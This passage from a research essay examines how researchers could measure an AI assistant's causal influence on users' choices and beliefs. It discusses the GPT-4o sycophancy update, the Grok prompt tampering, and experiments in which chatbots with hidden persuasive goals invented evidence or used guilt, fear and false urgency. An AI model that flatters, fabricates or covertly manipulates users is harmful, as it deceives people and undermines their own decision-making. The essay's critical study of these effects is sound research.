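ChatGPT can also influence people by sending them to particular websites. Many companies now rewrite their pages hoping that AI assistants will link to them, and some cite enormous growth in visits as proof that this works. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth*, show how misleading such figures can be. Both work for Glasp, whose website they studied, so they had a commercial interest in the result. They also published only relative changes in visits, not the actual numbers.

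In January 2026, Glasp began rewriting titles and summaries on its pages about YouTube videos. It also added new pages and removed some old ones, but left the rest of the site alone. Monthly visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold between January and May. Daily visits rose 38-fold between the lowest day in early January and the highest day in May, but both days were unusual.

Much of this growth happened because more people were following links from ChatGPT. Visits to the changed section rose 6.1-fold, while visits to the untouched pages rose 3.5-fold, a ratio of about 1.75. This comparison is difference-in-differences with ratios instead of subtraction, and it assumes that both groups of pages would have grown by the same factor without the changes.

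That assumption looks doubtful because the YouTube pages were already gaining on the rest of the site by about 11 percent a month before January. Four more months at that rate would produce a 1.5-fold difference (1.11⁴), so most of the 1.75-fold difference could have arisen without any changes.

Watanabe and Nakayashiki also used a method that accounts for the earlier trend and estimated that the changes caused an immediate 1.8-fold jump. But when they tested false starting dates in 2025, they sometimes found jumps almost as large. They reasonably describe the result as suggestive rather than conclusive.

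Even a precise estimate would measure the effect of rewriting the pages rather than ChatGPT's effect on the people who visited them. Some visitors might have found the same page through a search engine, just as some Amazon shoppers would have found a recommended product without the link.

### Access to an assistant and what it says

An outage or ban cuts off all of an assistant's uses at the same time. An investor who loses access to ChatGPT can no longer get its assessment of a company or use it to summarize a long report quickly, and either loss could reduce trading. Most of these studies therefore measure the effect of having access to an assistant, not the effect of the content of its answers.

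A fall in trading volume during a ChatGPT outage isn't enough to show whether ChatGPT had been pushing traders in one direction. Suppose ChatGPT encourages 100 people to buy a stock and another 100 to sell it. During an outage, 200 fewer people would trade, but the balance between buying and selling would stay the same. If ChatGPT had encouraged all 200 to buy, the outage would reduce trading by the same amount but would also remove a strong push toward buying.

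One outage study comes closer to measuring how the content of ChatGPT's answers affects decisions. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes how Xiumin Martin and colleagues had ChatGPT read 19 years of earnings calls, in which company executives discuss their results, and rate how positive each one was. Retail investors' trades matched these ratings more closely after ChatGPT's release, but the match almost disappeared during outages.

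This suggests that ChatGPT affected the direction of trades as well as their number. But the researchers generated the ratings themselves, so they don't know what ChatGPT told any investor. If a call contained good news, any competent summary would have been positive. We would expect the same result if ChatGPT helped people understand the calls. It doesn't show whether a more optimistic or pessimistic assistant would have led them to trade differently.

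*How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses records of investors' exchanges with an AI service, data that the outage studies lack. The overall tone of the AI's answers correlated with same-day stock returns. But this evidence is descriptive, and the same news could have affected both the answers and the prices.

A limited search found no natural experiment, up to December 2026, that measured how an AI assistant affected political or health beliefs. The Change.org study comes closest to politics, but it measured support for petitions written with AI's help, not whether using AI changed anyone's views. One likely reason is a lack of suitable data. Most surveys of political opinion are too infrequent to capture the effect of a two-hour outage, whereas financial exchanges record trades to the fraction of a second.

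Even with better surveys, an outage would show only how beliefs differ when people can't use the assistant. To find out whether its answers favor one side and persuade people, researchers need cases where the answers change while people keep using it.

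## Which instruments could isolate what an assistant says

A new model or system prompt, unlike an outage or a ban, can change an assistant's answers while people keep using it. But changing the system prompt does not fully determine what people read, because users also shape the conversation.

### Random prompts, non-random conversations

*What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) distinguishes several effects that researchers often treat as one. Its main example is a study that randomly assigns each participant a polite or a rude chatbot to test whether uncivil political conversations change attitudes toward democratic institutions.

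| Effect | Question | Does random assignment answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | What happens if we assign someone to the rude chatbot? | Yes |
| Policy | What happens if a company deploys the rude chatbot instead of the polite one? | Yes, if the chatbot follows the same rules throughout the study |
| Realized conversation | What if this person had had a different conversation? | No |
| Feature | What does incivility itself do? | Only with further assumptions |

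A policy is the full set of rules, including the system prompt and the model, that determines the chatbot's next reply from the conversation so far. People assigned to the same chatbot usually face the same policy, but not if the chatbot learns during the study. For example, it might learn that an argument works on skeptics and use it on later participants, who then face a different policy from earlier ones.

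Fresh and Shin imagine a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll who both get the rude chatbot, which opens both conversations in the same way. The therapist calms things down and the exchange is soon fairly civil, while the troll replies with an insult and makes it nastier. The researchers chose the prompt at random, but how much incivility each person experienced depended on who they were.

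Suppose half the people with the rude chatbot resemble the therapist and half resemble the troll. Conversations turn nasty for 10 percent of the therapists and 90 percent of the trolls. Therapists rate their trust in institutions at 60 out of 100, trolls rate theirs at 30, and the conversations don't change either rating. Trust then averages 33 among people who had nasty conversations and 57 among people who had civil ones. A researcher who compared the transcripts would estimate that incivility lowers trust by 24 points, when it actually has no effect.

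The random prompt can still serve as an instrument for incivility. But if conversations with the polite chatbot never turn uncivil, 90 percent of the compliers in this example are trolls, so we can learn little about therapists from the estimate. The exclusion restriction fails if the rude chatbot also seems less knowledgeable or makes people give up sooner. Monotonicity fails if the rude chatbot makes some people more conciliatory than the polite one would.

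*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) assigned people to chatbots from three providers to discuss a dilemma, then had them write advice about it. Each person's advice shared more words with their own chatbot's messages than with messages from another person's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. The chatbot may have influenced their wording, but it may also have echoed phrases they had used first. The study found no sign that people in the same condition wrote more similar advice.

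### Five candidate instruments

Several events and company practices change what an assistant tells people, and each could serve as an instrument.

| Instrument | First stage | Likeliest breach of the exclusion restriction | Is monotonicity plausible? | Compliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model or system-prompt update | Large if it changes many answers | It changes several features of the answers, and people may hear about it | Yes for a blunt instruction, less so for a new model | Users whose questions get a different kind of answer |
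| Company A/B test | Usually small | It changes several features of the answers | Doubtful if it affects users differently | Users in the test whose answers change |
| Automatic routing between models | Large if the models answer differently | The models also differ in speed and accuracy | Fairly plausible near a cutoff | Users whose questions fall near the cutoff |
| Random variation between replies | Large for product picks, small for a consistent slant | The replies also differ in tone or length | Yes, because the user gets one of two known replies | Users whose question could produce either reply |
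| Free subscription to one assistant | Depends on how many people switch | Assistants differ in many ways, and free access may increase use | Yes for which assistant people use, less so for what it tells them | People who switch because of the offer |

Unlike random assignment in an A/B test, updates and routing may also be related to other influences on what users decide and believe. An update may reach everyone in the same week as some other event, and a router may choose a model based on what the user asked.

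### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

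The update has some advantages as a natural experiment. OpenAI did not announce it in advance, so users could not easily have planned around it. If OpenAI recorded when each account received the new version, and the order was unrelated to how people used ChatGPT, researchers could compare accounts that already had it with accounts still waiting. The gradual return to the old version might allow a second comparison.

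OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so nobody had measured the first stage at launch. Researchers could still measure it by running a sample of users' questions through both versions and rating the replies. Both versions would probably convert miles to kilometers the same way, but one might respond cautiously to a plan to quit a job and the other enthusiastically. The likely compliers are therefore people who asked questions like the one about quitting.

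The small A/B test that OpenAI ran before the release could have given cleaner evidence. It tracked usage, thumbs-up ratings and preferences between replies, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. These measures don't show whether the new version changed what people did. OpenAI could have asked both groups in a follow-up survey whether they had gone ahead with the plans they discussed.

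Researchers would also need to know what each user was inclined to do beforehand, because sycophancy pushes people in different directions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) studied people who leaned toward opposite choices. Compared with the control group, a chat with GPT-5.2 narrowed the gap between their decisions by about 25 percent. With a more sycophantic prompt, the chat did not measurably narrow it. If the April update made cautious users more cautious and bold users bolder, the average decision might not have changed.

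The update also included changes meant to improve how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, and OpenAI suspects that these combined to cause the sycophancy. A difference between versions could therefore come from better memory as well as from flattery. A before-and-after comparison would also be between weekdays and a weekend, when people may ask about different things.

Sunday's emergency fix may be a more useful instrument than the update, because it changed the model's instructions but not the model. Comparing conversations from shortly before and after the fix would rule out differences in training. But OpenAI began the rollback the next day, so there was little time to observe any effect on decisions.

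A more visible change can cause other problems. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after users objected. Once people can switch back, the model they use is partly their own choice. Anger at losing a favorite model could also change how they respond to advice, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

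### Grok and South Africa

The Grok episode in May 2025 involved a much narrower change. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes a statement from xAI, the company behind Grok, that someone made an unauthorized change to the chatbot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change told the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok added remarks about attacks on white farmers in South Africa to unrelated answers, including one about a baseball player's statistics.

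The change to Grok's prompt was not a response to questions about unrelated topics such as sports or cooking, so people who asked about those topics shortly before the change are a reasonable comparison group for people who asked while it was in effect, apart from differences in who is online at each hour. The first stage is the increase in the share of replies that mention South Africa, which researchers could count because the replies were public. Monotonicity is plausible, since the instruction probably didn't stop Grok from mentioning South Africa to anyone. The compliers are people who asked about something else and got remarks about South Africa because of the change.

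The exclusion restriction is harder to defend. Someone who reads about farm attacks in an answer about baseball may conclude that Grok is broken or that someone has tampered with it. That could make them distrust the claim, so the estimate would not apply to a remark that seemed natural. Press coverage could also have changed the views of the comparison group. The prompt change may have affected other topics too. The Decoder (2025) reports that Grok had also questioned the Holocaust death toll, and that xAI did not say whether the same change caused this.

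To estimate an effect on beliefs, researchers would have needed X's records of who saw each reply and a survey of both groups before the story spread. If half of the replies during the episode mentioned South Africa and each mention moved attitudes by 0.07 standard deviations (the complier effect in the eight-week experiment with hidden arguments), the intent-to-treat effect would be 0.035 standard deviations. Detecting it would take about 13,000 people per group.

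The public replies may not have reached many other people. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that the median Grok reply in its data got 44 views and no likes, and that 77 percent of users had prompted Grok only once. One person's question could still expose several others to the reply, so researchers would have to count readers as well as the people who asked.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change and said someone had bypassed its review process. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, according to IT-Online. If those records are complete, outside researchers can date later changes to the prompt without relying on users to notice them.

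### A/B tests and weak instruments

A company can avoid most of these timing problems by giving a new version to a random group of users. But most A/B tests make small changes that barely affect exposure, which makes them weak instruments.

A weak instrument makes estimates imprecise because the Wald ratio divides by the first stage. The hidden instruction in the eight-week experiment raised exposure by 51 percentage points. A test that raised exposure by only 5 points would need about 100 times as many people to estimate the complier effect with the same precision.

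Weak instruments can also bring back the bias that randomization was supposed to remove. Randomly assigned groups still differ slightly by chance. One group might contain more anxious people, who seek more reassurance and also make more cautious decisions. If the test barely changes how much reassurance people get, much of the difference in reassurance between the groups comes from this chance imbalance, and anxiety confounds the estimate.

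Peysakhovich and Eckles (2017), in *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables*, studied how to deal with this when a company has run many tests. Researchers can plot each test group's average outcome against its average exposure and estimate the effect from the slope of the best-fitting line. They need only these averages, which companies with automated testing systems usually already store.

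Adding more tests of the same size doesn't remove the bias. In a simple version of the model, the bias that remains is:

bias in an ordinary comparison of users × N / (N + S)

N is the variance in average exposure caused by chance differences between groups, and S is the variance caused by the tests. Suppose the share of replies that reassure users varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. In groups of 10,000 people, the average varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 / √10,000, or 0.1 points, so N is 0.01. If the tests also change the average by about 0.1 points, S is 0.01 too, and half of the original bias remains no matter how many tests are run.

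Using fewer tests can therefore give a better estimate. If researchers could pick out tests that typically change the average by 0.5 points, S would be 0.25 and only about 4 percent of the bias would remain. Peysakhovich and Eckles discard tests whose effect on exposure could easily be due to chance. They decide how strict to be by splitting each test group in two, estimating the effect from one half and checking how well it predicts outcomes in the other.

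They evaluated this with 798 test groups from Facebook. The changes in exposure came from real tests, but they simulated the outcomes so that they would know the right answer. The standard instrumental-variable method reduced the squared error by more than 70 percent compared with a simple analysis of users, and discarding weak tests reduced it further. This is good evidence that the method helps with weak instruments, but it doesn't show that the exclusion restriction holds in real tests, because the simulation assumed that it did.

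A single test often changes several things, which Peysakhovich and Eckles call a "fat hand" intervention. Many tests together can separate the effects if they change the features in different proportions. Suppose one test raises a chatbot's warmth by 2 units and its length by 1, and users follow 5 percent more of its suggestions. Another raises warmth by 1 and length by 2, and users follow 4 percent more. If w and l are the effects of one unit of warmth and length, then:

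2w + l = 5 and w + 2l = 4, so w = 2 and l = 1

Separating the effects of a chatbot's features, such as warmth and length, requires at least as many tests as features, and researchers have to measure every feature that matters. If two tests used to estimate the effects of warmth and length also made the chatbot less accurate, and nobody measured accuracy, both estimates could be wrong.

OpenAI says it often tests many small changes separately before combining them into an update. If it tested those changes on random groups of users and kept the results, this could help separate the effect of flattery from the effect of memory.

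### Models that change between questions

Some assistants automatically choose which model answers a question. This choice is usually a poor instrument because it may depend on the question. If an assistant sends difficult medical questions to a slower model, people who get that model may already be more worried about their health.

Researchers could get around this if the router scores each question and uses a cutoff to choose which model answers. They could then compare questions that score just above and just below the cutoff, which should be similar. The result would apply only to questions near the cutoff, and the slower model might influence people through the wait as well as through its answers.

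Outside researchers usually can't tell which model answered. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT did not show logged-out users which model they were using. The chatbot named a model when the researchers asked, but they could not verify the answer.

European law may give researchers access to some company data. In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that ChatGPT's search function now has duties that include giving access to data. But *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) notes that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information and not the conversational part. Researchers may therefore get search data without the conversations they would need.

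### Random variation between replies

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question because it chooses its words partly at random. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeatedly asked ChatGPT the same shopping questions, only 18 percent of the products named in two replies appeared in both. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted different names for the same product as different products. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) notes that replies vary even when developers set this randomness to zero, because of how computers round numbers and process requests in batches.

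*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) proposes treating each reply as an experiment on one person. The company records the reply the user saw and at least one other the system could have shown. Researchers then look only at conversations in which the replies differ in the feature being studied.

Suppose an assistant generates two replies for each of 3,000 people who ask about phones, then shows each person one of the two at random. The table gives the share who buy a certain phone among those whose reply named it and those whose reply did not.

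| Which replies named the phone | People who saw it named | Share who bought it | People who did not | Share who bought it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,000 | 60% | 0 | – |
| Only one | 500 | 30% | 500 | 22% |
| Neither | 0 | – | 1,000 | 5% |

Overall, 50 percent of people who saw the phone named bought it, compared with about 11 percent of those who did not. Most of this 39-point gap exists because the assistant nearly always names the phone to people who already want something like it. In the middle row, chance alone decided which reply people saw, and naming the phone raised the share who bought it by 8 points. If a system is more likely to give one reply than the other, researchers also need to know the odds and adjust for them.

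This also helps with a difficulty Fresh and Shin raise about messages later in a conversation. Those messages depend on what the user has already written, and hardly any two conversations have the same history. If researchers can compare the reply a person saw with another the model could have produced at that point, they don't need two people with the same history. They need the complete input, including anything the chatbot remembered from earlier sessions. To generate alternatives afterward, they must use the same model, instructions and randomness setting.

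The replies in the middle row will usually differ in other ways too. Athey and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes two loan appeals for each reader. The more concrete appeal might also make the reader feel guiltier. Comparing the two measures the effect of the more concrete appeal as a whole, including any added guilt. That may differ from the effect of concreteness alone.

Random variation is least useful for studying a consistent slant, because if every reply favors the same candidate, there are no contrasting replies to compare. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that the amounts a model recommended varied when it answered the same prompt again, but the broad pattern of its advice was stable. The method could therefore help show whether a particular recommendation affects how much someone saves, but not what would happen if the assistant's whole approach to saving changed.

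### Free subscriptions

Researchers could randomly offer people a free subscription to either ChatGPT or Gemini. Suppose 70 percent of those offered ChatGPT and 30 percent of those offered Gemini mainly use ChatGPT, and everyone else mainly uses Gemini. The offer then changes which assistant 40 percent of people mainly use.

The effect of offering ChatGPT on what people read depends on how the assistants differ. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79 percent of replies that recommended products, compared with 7 percent for Gemini. If subscribers got similar answers, offering ChatGPT would raise the share of product recommendations containing a personal preference by 0.40 × (79 − 7), or about 29 percentage points. But the researchers tested versions that required no login, so a paid version might behave differently.

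A free subscription could have a much smaller effect on which products people see than on how the assistant presents them. ChatGPT's product lists overlapped with those in Google's AI Overviews about as much as with ChatGPT's own earlier lists. The subscription could therefore be a strong instrument for how an assistant presents a recommendation but a weak one for what it recommends.

The offer of a free subscription would change much besides what an assistant says, including the sources people see and how often they use an assistant. Researchers would learn least about people loyal to one product, who are unlikely to switch because of the offer.

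*Directional AI Advice* (2026) shows that differences between assistants could matter in health care. Models from different developers varied widely in how strongly they cautioned against medication. In the experiment, access to a chatbot that advised caution reduced the chance that a doctor's visit ended in a prescription and increased diagnostic testing. Both changes match the advice in the conversation logs, which suggests that the direction of the advice mattered. But the experiment compared patients who had the chatbot with patients who didn't, so preparing for the visit could also have contributed. Assigning patients to chatbots that give different advice about medication would test the effect of the advice more directly.

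### When tone, length and accuracy change together

One objection to these instruments is that none of them isolates what an assistant says, because a model update can change its tone, accuracy and length together. If users follow its advice more often afterward, dividing that increase by the change in warmth attributes the whole increase to warmth, including any part caused by other changes. The estimate could even have the wrong sign if a warmer tone makes people less likely to follow advice but longer explanations more than offset that effect.

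There is good evidence that features change together. In the 707-issue experiments, instructing the AI to use facts made it more persuasive but less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained models to persuade, which raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. An update based on such methods could not serve as an instrument for accuracy alone.

The objection is much weaker if the question is about the update as a whole. When people are randomly assigned to the old or new version, the difference in outcomes between the two groups measures the effect of the whole update, whatever mixture of features produced it. OpenAI needed to know that effect when deciding whether to withdraw the April update, and a regulator would need it to judge whether the update led people to make worse decisions.

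The total effect measured with one model may not apply to another. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, switching to the more sycophantic prompt changed the gap between people's decisions about six times as much with GPT-5.2 as with GPT-4o. A company also can't tell from the total effect whether removing the flattery would solve the problem or leave the inaccurate advice that was causing most of the harm.

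Researchers can sometimes design an experiment that holds the other features constant. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) studied how people respond when an AI financial adviser declines to answer some questions. The researchers chose those questions at random, so people's reactions could not be due to the adviser answering only when it was more likely to be right.

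Free-flowing conversations are harder to control. Fresh and Shin suggest randomizing one message partway through. A chatbot could discuss a policy normally for several turns and then, for a random half of users, add one sentence about the policy's cost. The researchers would know exactly what they had changed. But the sentence could affect people through its tone as well as its content, and its effect might depend on what the user had already said.

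## Telling manipulation apart from other influence

A true claim and an invented one can change opinion by the same amount, so even an experiment that isolates the effect of one sentence doesn't show whether the sentence manipulated anyone.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) updates a conspiracy study mentioned earlier. It found that arguing for a conspiracy theory and arguing against it had nearly equal effects in practice. In four experiments, 3,996 US adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a chatbot that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

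In the first experiment, the chatbot was a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size between these two effects could easily be due to chance. The experiment had no neutral conversation for comparison, but in earlier experiments of this kind, people who discussed something else showed almost no change.

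User satisfaction didn't reveal the problem either. In the first two experiments, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define manipulation by how it works. They use "persuasion" as an umbrella term for two kinds of influence:

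- Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.
- Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to undermine people's ability to make their own decisions.

Deception is one form of manipulation, but manipulation doesn't have to create a false belief. A companion chatbot could play on someone's loneliness to sell them a subscription without saying anything untrue.

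Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Many say it does, but a person can recognize a guilt trip and still give in to it. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition doesn't require manipulation to be hidden, or the AI or its developer to intend it.

El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm done by the process from harm done by the outcome. Manipulation harms a person's autonomy even if the result is good, as when a lie gets someone to quit smoking. Rational persuasion can have a bad outcome, as when someone follows good nutritional advice and serves a child a meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it. The outcome alone therefore can't show whether someone was manipulated.

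Manipulation is hard to separate from other influence in practice because one conversation can contain both. A fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and also shame a client about their body. An appeal to emotion isn't always manipulative, since an accurate warning about a serious disease ought to be worrying. Examining individual messages therefore makes more sense than labeling a whole conversation.

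### The European Union's test

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains the European Commission's guidelines, which list four conditions that must all hold:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
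3. The techniques aim to materially distort people's behavior, or have that effect. This means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behavior causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behavior and the harm.

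The third condition depends partly on what a person would otherwise have decided, so a randomized experiment could help a regulator apply it. But a changed decision isn't enough, because a material distortion has to be substantial and go beyond lawful persuasion. An emotional appeal is generally lawful if it is transparent and the information is accurate. The company doesn't have to intend the distortion. The guidelines draw on EU consumer law, under which a regulator only has to show that a practice is likely to influence decisions, not that it did.

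Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe, widespread, long-lasting and reversible it is, and on how vulnerable the affected people are. Requiring significant harm makes the ban much narrower than the definition by El-Sayed and colleagues. A chatbot that lied to sell someone a slightly worse phone would be manipulative, but probably not illegal under this article. The ban also excludes false statements that a model makes by mistake, if the provider has warned users that they can occur.

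The ban has been in force since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission said it would enforce the prohibitions from August 2, 2026. The Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor share responsibility for enforcement. The latest additions to Article 5 took effect on December 2, 2026, but they concern sexual images, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) explains. The guidelines on manipulation are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law.

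Both definitions require evidence beyond the size of a shift. Researchers can measure whether the claims were accurate, which techniques the chatbot used, whether users knew its aim, and whether they endorse the change once they learn how it happened.

### Were the claims accurate?

Costello and colleagues had AI models extract the checkable claims from each conversation and rate their accuracy from 0 to 100 using live web searches. The table counts claims that scored below 40 as false.

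| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | False claims | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory by about 60 percent, while arguing against one remained about as effective. Part of the drop came from the 15 percent of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. In those conversations, it often argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64 percent of the standard version's.

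Each row of the table is a separate experiment with its own participants, so the researchers did not assign the accuracy instruction at random. Arguing against the theories had about the same effect in each experiment, which suggests that the groups were similar enough to compare. Randomizing the instruction within one experiment would give stronger evidence.

Checking claims one at a time can miss arguments that mislead through their choice of facts. For example, a chatbot could truthfully describe a secret government experiment from the 1950s without mentioning that nothing connects it to the theory under discussion. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promoting a theory raised belief in it by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two experiments and by 5.1 points in the third.

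To test whether a chatbot can mislead people by leaving facts out, researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot that gives a complete account or one that gives only the true facts favoring one side. Everyone would answer factual questions about the topic before and after using the chatbot. If the selective chatbot makes people's answers less accurate, it has misled them, even though everything it said was true.

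More false claims did not necessarily mean more influence. In the fourth experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four leading models of the time, all allowed to invent evidence. When arguing for conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points with 41 percent of its claims false, and Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 points with 89 percent false. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to argue for the theories and argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points.

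### Which techniques did the chatbot use?

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured separately how often a model manipulates and how well it works. This Google DeepMind research tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a fictional health supplement. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

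- One group read cards with one-sided arguments and did not talk to an AI.
- Another talked to an AI that had a hidden goal of persuading them. Its instructions did not tell it to manipulate and told it not to deceive.
- The last group talked to an AI with the same kind of hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques.

Another model searched the AI's replies about public policy for eight manipulative techniques: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging an out-group, undermining trust in other sources, making people doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the AI had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when it did not.

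The researchers measured how well the influence worked by counting how many of the people who initially leaned the other way switched sides. The shares below are calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios.

| Topic | Cards | AI not told to manipulate | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

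On public policy, the AI manipulated more than three times as often when told to, but the share of people who switched rose by only 3 points, which could be due to chance. Counting manipulative replies would therefore have been a poor way to estimate how many people changed their minds. The 15-point gap between the cards and the AI that was not told to manipulate is evidence of influence, but not necessarily of manipulation.

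On health, instructing the AI to manipulate raised switching by 14 points, so manipulative techniques may matter more on some topics than on others. But the researchers did not count manipulative replies about health, and the two sets of instructions differed in more than one way, so something other than manipulation may have caused the increase. Users also found the AI repetitive on health, and more so when it was not told to manipulate.

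In conversations about public policy, people were less likely to change their minds when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged an out-group. Even these results don't show which techniques work, because they are correlations. The AI may, for example, have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

The counts are uncertain. The rating model was correct about 95 percent of the time on clear examples but only 57 percent on a harder set. On a small sample of hard cases, experts agreed with the model only slightly more than chance would predict, and they agreed with ordinary people no more than chance would predict. The 8.8 percent figure could therefore be far off, though the difference between the two groups is too large for random rating errors to explain.

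A clearer test would randomize the technique. Each person would see one of two replies that give the same facts, only one of which also appeals to guilt.

### Did people know the chatbot's aim?

In the eight-week experiment with hidden arguments, users became only slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. But asking people what they noticed misses the most successful deceptions, which was also a problem in the survey about fake ads.

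Researchers could tell a random half of participants beforehand which position the chatbot was instructed to argue for. But such a warning can make people discount good arguments as well as bad ones, so the experiment needs both an accurate chatbot and a misleading one.

Suppose each chatbot moves opinion by 10 points without the warning. With the warning, the accurate chatbot moves it by 8 points and the misleading one by 3. General suspicion explains about 2 points of the misleading chatbot's 7-point drop. The other 5 points suggest that its influence depended on people not knowing its aim.

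Even if the warning made no difference, the chatbot could still be manipulative. The EU's ban also covers techniques that people recognize but cannot resist, and someone who knows that a chatbot is arguing for one side may still be unable to tell which of its claims are false.

### Do people endorse the change afterward?

Someone who learns that a chatbot steered them may be glad of the result or may want to undo it. Costello and colleagues came close to testing which reaction people have. After people had talked to a chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory, the researchers told them that it might have used false information. A second AI then rebutted the first chatbot's false claims.

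In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after this correction and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. One person's belief that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behavior rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation and fell to 10 after the second.

The correction more than reversed the average effect, but participants received it immediately, whereas a user misled outside the study may never get one. The study also combined disclosure with new arguments, so it doesn't show what disclosure alone would have done. The researchers asked people what they now believed, but not whether they approved of how their belief had changed. Someone could drop a false belief without minding the attempt to persuade them, or keep a true one while resenting the trick that led them to it.

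To measure endorsement, researchers could ask people whether they want to keep their new view and whether they would have agreed in advance to this kind of influence. A random half would answer before seeing the chatbot's instructions and a list of its false or selective claims, and the other half would answer afterward. Researchers would present this material without arguing for either side. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much people's approval depended on not knowing how the chatbot had influenced them.

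### When the influence produces the endorsement

A person's approval of an influence may itself be a result of that influence, and it may be more sincere the more completely the manipulation succeeds. For example, someone may believe a chatbot that tells them all newspapers lie, and still be grateful to it after learning that it was following hidden instructions.

One reply is to measure how much of the approval comes from the influence. Researchers could describe the same conversation to people who never had it and ask whether they would accept being influenced that way. If 60 percent of those who had the conversation approve, compared with 20 percent of similar people who did not, the conversation raised approval by 40 percentage points. But people can also come to appreciate accurate information after receiving it, so this gap alone would not prove manipulation.

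Researchers could also ask people before the conversation which kinds of influence they would accept. A smoker might agree to frightening but accurate messages and refuse invented statistics. The chatbot cannot have shaped that answer, although earlier experiences, including other conversations with AI, may have.

A third reply is that correction tends to undo some kinds of influence and not others. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave the same corrective conversation to people who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory and to people who had heard arguments against one. The conversation reversed the effect of the arguments for the theory but preserved the effect of the arguments against it. This suggests people had not simply become attached to whatever the chatbot told them.

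The correction was also an attempt to influence people, so it isn't neutral. No test can fully remove this problem, because other influences have already shaped how people judge their beliefs. Defining manipulation by its process avoids relying only on whether people later endorse the influence. Under that definition, a lie that gets someone to quit smoking still counts as manipulation, even if the person is later grateful for it.

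### Whether a chatbot caused one person's harm

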